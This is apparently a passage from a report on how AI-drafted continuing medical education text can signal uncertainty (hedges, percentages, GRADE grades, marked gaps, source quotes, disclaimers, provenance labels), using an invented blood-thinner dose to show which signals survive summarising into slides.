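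People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording reflected the model's confidence, their estimates came closer to that confidence, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers's employer, says the results suggest developers could train models to help users gauge uncertainty.

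This is good evidence that hedges can work for the person who reads the answer first. It also suggests a risk for course authors, who often ask a model to expand brief notes into full teaching text. The extra explanation may make a doubtful claim more convincing without adding evidence for it.

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band and colleagues trained a model to write text that helps readers make well-calibrated forecasts. The model, a version of the small Llama 2, wrote a paragraph on a subject. A simulated reader then used the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question, and the training rewarded paragraphs that led to accurate, well-calibrated probabilities. The model learned to include phrases such as an estimated percentage chance. Readers of its paragraphs made better-calibrated forecasts than readers of text from models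 trained only to be factual, with about the same accuracy. The improvement carried over to biomedical questions.

That experiment's approach suits training material well, although the experiment itself is now mainly of historical interest as a test of a model. The approach is to score a paragraph by whether the reader ends up with the right degree of belief. In an extension that nobody seems to have tried, a developer could have another model shorten the paragraph before the reader sees it, which would reward signals of uncertainty that survive the shortening.

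The review *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) argues that people can rely on a model's advice to the right degree only if the model communicates its uncertainty well. In a course, the people who need that information may be reading a text two or three steps removed from the model's output.

### Hedges, percentages and evidence grades

Verbal hedges such as "probably" are easy to write and read naturally, and the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues support using them. But readers disagree about what the words mean. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) found that people took "very likely" to mean a probability well below what the panel intended, which was more than 90%. Hedges are also easy to cut, as Peters and Chin-Yee's study of AI summaries showed.

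Percentages are more precise than words, and Budescu and colleagues found that putting numbers beside the words helped readers. The main objection is that the numbers may be wrong. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes research in which four language models and a group of people estimated how well they would do at trivia, predictions and a picture-guessing game. Both tended to overestimate their performance. A model's "90% confident" deserves little weight until someone has checked how often the model is right when it says this about similar questions.

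Percentages also sound odd in prose. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that is "1/365 certain" of somebody's birthday. In medicine, percentages are ambiguous too, because readers expect a percentage beside a treatment to describe patients. Someone could easily read the 70% in "works in older adults (70%)" as a success rate.

Guideline panels already have a common system for describing uncertain evidence, called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. The panel lowers the rating if, for example, the studies have a high risk of bias, disagree with each other, are too small to be precise, or tested different patients from those the guideline covers. It can raise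 the rating for observational evidence if the effect is very large. The panel then decides separately whether to make a strong or a weak recommendation.

GRADE also suggests standard wording. A treatment "reduces" strokes if the certainty is high, "probably reduces" them if it is moderate and "may reduce" them if it is low. This gives "may" a fixed meaning, at least for readers who know the system, and lets an editor check the word against the panel's rating. Maida and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 matched its wording to the recommendation far more often when asked to consider the strength and the evidence, so a model can follow such a scheme when prompted.

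A guideline's grade describes the research behind a recommendation, not how accurately the model remembers it. A model could get the dose wrong in a strong recommendation and still correctly label it "strong", which would make the wrong dose more persuasive. A model that assigns its own grade is also making a judgement that guideline panels spend months on. Models should copy a grade only from a guideline they can quote.

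### Gaps, source passages and disclaimers

A model can leave a marked gap, such as "[dose not confirmed]", instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to decide when to do this. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and declined to answer if they were not. This reduced wrong answers from all four models but also removed some right ones, so the method did worse under ordinary scoring. When the question stated how answers would be scored, the method did better than the models' ordinary answers at every penalty tested for wrong answers.

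The method can't find an error that a model makes every time. Outdated advice is a likely example, because a model trained mostly on the old guideline may give the old dose both times it is asked. A hurried editor might also fill the gap from memory or delete the whole line. Deleting the line would remove the warning along with the visible gap, and missing warnings are the kind of error that reviewers find hardest to notice.

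A source passage lets the editor compare the claim with the original. Ideally, software copies the passage directly from the guideline, because a model that retypes it could change a word. A check-by date is useful because a sound reference can become unreliable later, as happened with the retracted avacopan trial. The date might be a year away for most claims and much sooner for claims about a new drug.

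No trial seems to have tested whether putting a source passage beside each claim helps reviewers catch errors. The case for doing so is indirect, based on experiments in which reviewers missed many errors and most had to judge without the source. A passage can also mislead by leaving something out. In the invented slide set on a fictional blood thinner, a passage recommending 10 mg a day would have supported the slide if it had stopped before the lower dose for severe kidney disease. The passage should therefore include the sentences around the claim and a link to the full text.

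A general disclaimer such as "AI helped to draft this course and may have made errors" is the easiest signal to add, and ACCME already recommends telling learners when AI helped. The students who read that 20% of an AI's recommendations were wrong made fewer errors than those who read nothing about its accuracy, so a disclaimer that gives an error rate may help. But a general disclaimer covers the whole course, so it doesn't show readers which claims are wrong. It also usually appears on a title page, so people who copy a single slide don't copy the disclaimer with it.

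### One paragraph as a draft, a summary and a slide

Suppose a model drafts this advice on the fictional blood thinner:

*Adults take 10 mg once a day. Patients with severe kidney disease take 5 mg once a day.*

The model has good support for the first sentence. The dose in the second has only about a 70% chance of being right, and the guideline's recommendation there is weak and based on one small study. The table shows the paragraph under each option. An editor then shortens it for a summary, and a lecturer turns the summary into a slide. The edits are invented, but they keep the drug, the patient group and the number, as real edits of this kind often do.

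| Option | Draft paragraph | Summary | Line on the slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | Adults take 10 mg once a day. Patients with severe kidney disease take 5 mg once a day. | 10 mg daily, or 5 mg in severe kidney disease | Severe kidney disease: 5 mg |
| Verbal hedge | Adults take 10 mg once a day. Patients with severe kidney disease should probably take 5 mg once a day. | 10 mg daily, or 5 mg in severe kidney disease | Severe kidney disease: 5 mg |
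| Percentage | Adults take 10 mg once a day. Patients with severe kidney disease take 5 mg once a day (70% confident of this dose). | 10 mg daily, or 5 mg in severe kidney disease (70%) | Severe kidney disease: 5 mg (70%) |
| Evidence grade | Adults take 10 mg once a day. For severe kidney disease, the panel suggests 5 mg once a day (weak recommendation, low-certainty evidence). | 10 mg daily, or 5 mg in severe kidney disease (weak recommendation) | Severe kidney disease: consider 5 mg |
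| Marked gap | Adults take 10 mg once a day. Patients with severe kidney disease need a lower dose: [NOT CONFIRMED, CHECK GUIDELINE]. | 10 mg daily, lower in severe kidney disease [NOT CONFIRMED] | Severe kidney disease: [NOT CONFIRMED] |
| Source passage and date | Adults take 10 mg once a day. Patients with severe kidney disease take 5 mg once a day. Guideline, section 4: "reduce to 5 mg daily". Check by June 2027. | 10 mg daily, or 5 mg in severe kidney disease (guideline, section 4) | Severe kidney disease: 5 mg (guideline) |
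| General disclaimer | Adults take 10 mg once a day. Patients with severe kidney disease take 5 mg once a day. AI drafted this text, which may contain errors. | 10 mg daily, or 5 mg in severe kidney disease | Severe kidney disease: 5 mg |

The summary drops the verbal hedge and the disclaimer, so the slide is identical to the one made from the unmarked draft. The percentage remains, but its meaning is no longer clear. A doctor might read it as the share of patients who benefit or as a reduction in kidney function.

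The marked gap survives copying because the line makes no sense without it, so the lecturer has to look up the dose or drop the line. If the software finds the right source passage, that passage can show whether the dose is 5 mg before the text is copied, so it matters less that the quotation later disappears. The check-by date is still needed after copying, but it is missing from the slide. A provider would have to keep it in a separate list of claims and sources, where whoever maintains the course can find it.

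A weak recommendation is still weak after someone checks it, so that part of the uncertainty belongs in the sentence itself. "Consider 5 mg" is shorter than "5 mg (weak recommendation, low-certainty evidence)" and less likely to lose its meaning in a summary, though an editor can still cut "consider".

Each signal therefore suits a different problem. A model should supply the passage and a date when it has a reliable source, and leave a gap when it doesn't. If the evidence is weak, the model should use the panel's own cautious wording. A percentage can help the editor decide what to check first, as long as somebody removes it before learners see the text. These recommendations rest partly on invented edits. A proper test would give real editors drafts with each kind of signal and count how many signals and errors reach the final slides.

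### What provenance labels show

Provenance is the record of where a text came from, who or what wrote it, and who checked it. The best-known standard for it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group whose members include Adobe and Microsoft. Software that follows the standard attaches a signed record to a file. The record can list which program made the file, when it was made, and how it was later edited. The signature depends on the exact contents of the file and the record, so software can detect whether either has changed since signing.

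For a course, such a record could show that a particular AI tool produced the first version of a slide set and that a hospital's education office exported the final one, but not that the dose on slide 12 is right. A signed file with a wrong dose still passes the check, because the signature confirms only that the contents haven't changed.

The record is also easy to lose. If a lecturer copies one sentence into a new presentation, the record stays behind in the old file, so a missing record is not evidence that a person wrote the text. Some developers also use a text watermark, which slightly shifts the model's choice of words in a pattern that software can detect. The pattern can survive copying, but it weakens as people rewrite the text, and it doesn't indicate whether the text is accurate either.

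Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output in a form that machines can read and detect. The article began to apply in August 2026, with a few extra months for systems already on the market to add the marking. Organisations that use AI to generate text must also disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest.

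That second duty does not apply to text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. A provider that follows ACCME's rules would have a named reviewer for every slide, so a European provider with a similar arrangement would probably not have to tell learners about the AI. It is unclear whether a course for registered doctors counts as informing the public. The exception makes sense if the review is good, but the experiments on reviewers suggest that many reviews are not.

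A label that names the model and its version can help a provider trace a recurring mistake, as can the details that ACCME suggests disclosing. Learners would gain more from a record for each important claim that shows the passage supporting it, who compared the claim with that passage, and when. Neither C2PA nor Article 50 requires such a record.

### The case against heavy hedging

Hedging a well-supported claim is a mistake, even in text where a wrong claim could mislead thousands of people. Adrenaline is the established first treatment for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. If doctors learn from a course that adrenaline "may be considered", one of them could wait when a patient needs it at once.

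Wording every recommendation cautiously could make a model much less accurate. In Maida and colleagues' test, only 15 of the 59 recommendations were weak, so a model that did this would have matched the right strength in 25% of cases, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2 without any special instruction.

Readers also stop noticing warnings that appear everywhere. Hospitals have seen this with prescribing software, which interrupts doctors with alerts about allergies, doses and interactions. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts, depending on the study (*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, 2006). Many of those alerts were unimportant for the patient concerned, so overriding them was often reasonable. But people who get used to dismissing alerts may also dismiss an important one.

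Hedging too many claims could make an editor miss errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that a course has 300 claims, 10 of them wrong, and the editor has time to check 20. If the model hedges all 300, the editor has to choose at random and will find 0.7 errors on average (20 × 10 / 300). If it hedges only 20 claims and 8 of the errors are among them, the editor finds all 8. Hedging less is far more helpful here, even though it leaves two errors unmarked.

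Those two errors are the best argument against selective marking. A reader who gets used to it may assume that unmarked claims have been verified, and an unmarked error then does more harm than it would in a text with no marks. The added harm depends on how well the model separates its right claims from its wrong ones. If a model marks claims almost at random, an editor would do better to ignore the marks and check the claims that could hurt patients most if wrong.

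Some hedges, such as "Consult the latest guidance" at the end of a dosing paragraph, let the writer disclaim responsibility but don't tell the learner which dose to doubt. An editor can safely cut them. If the model has a specific reason for doubt, such as a kidney dose it could not find in the guideline, it should state that reason beside the dose.
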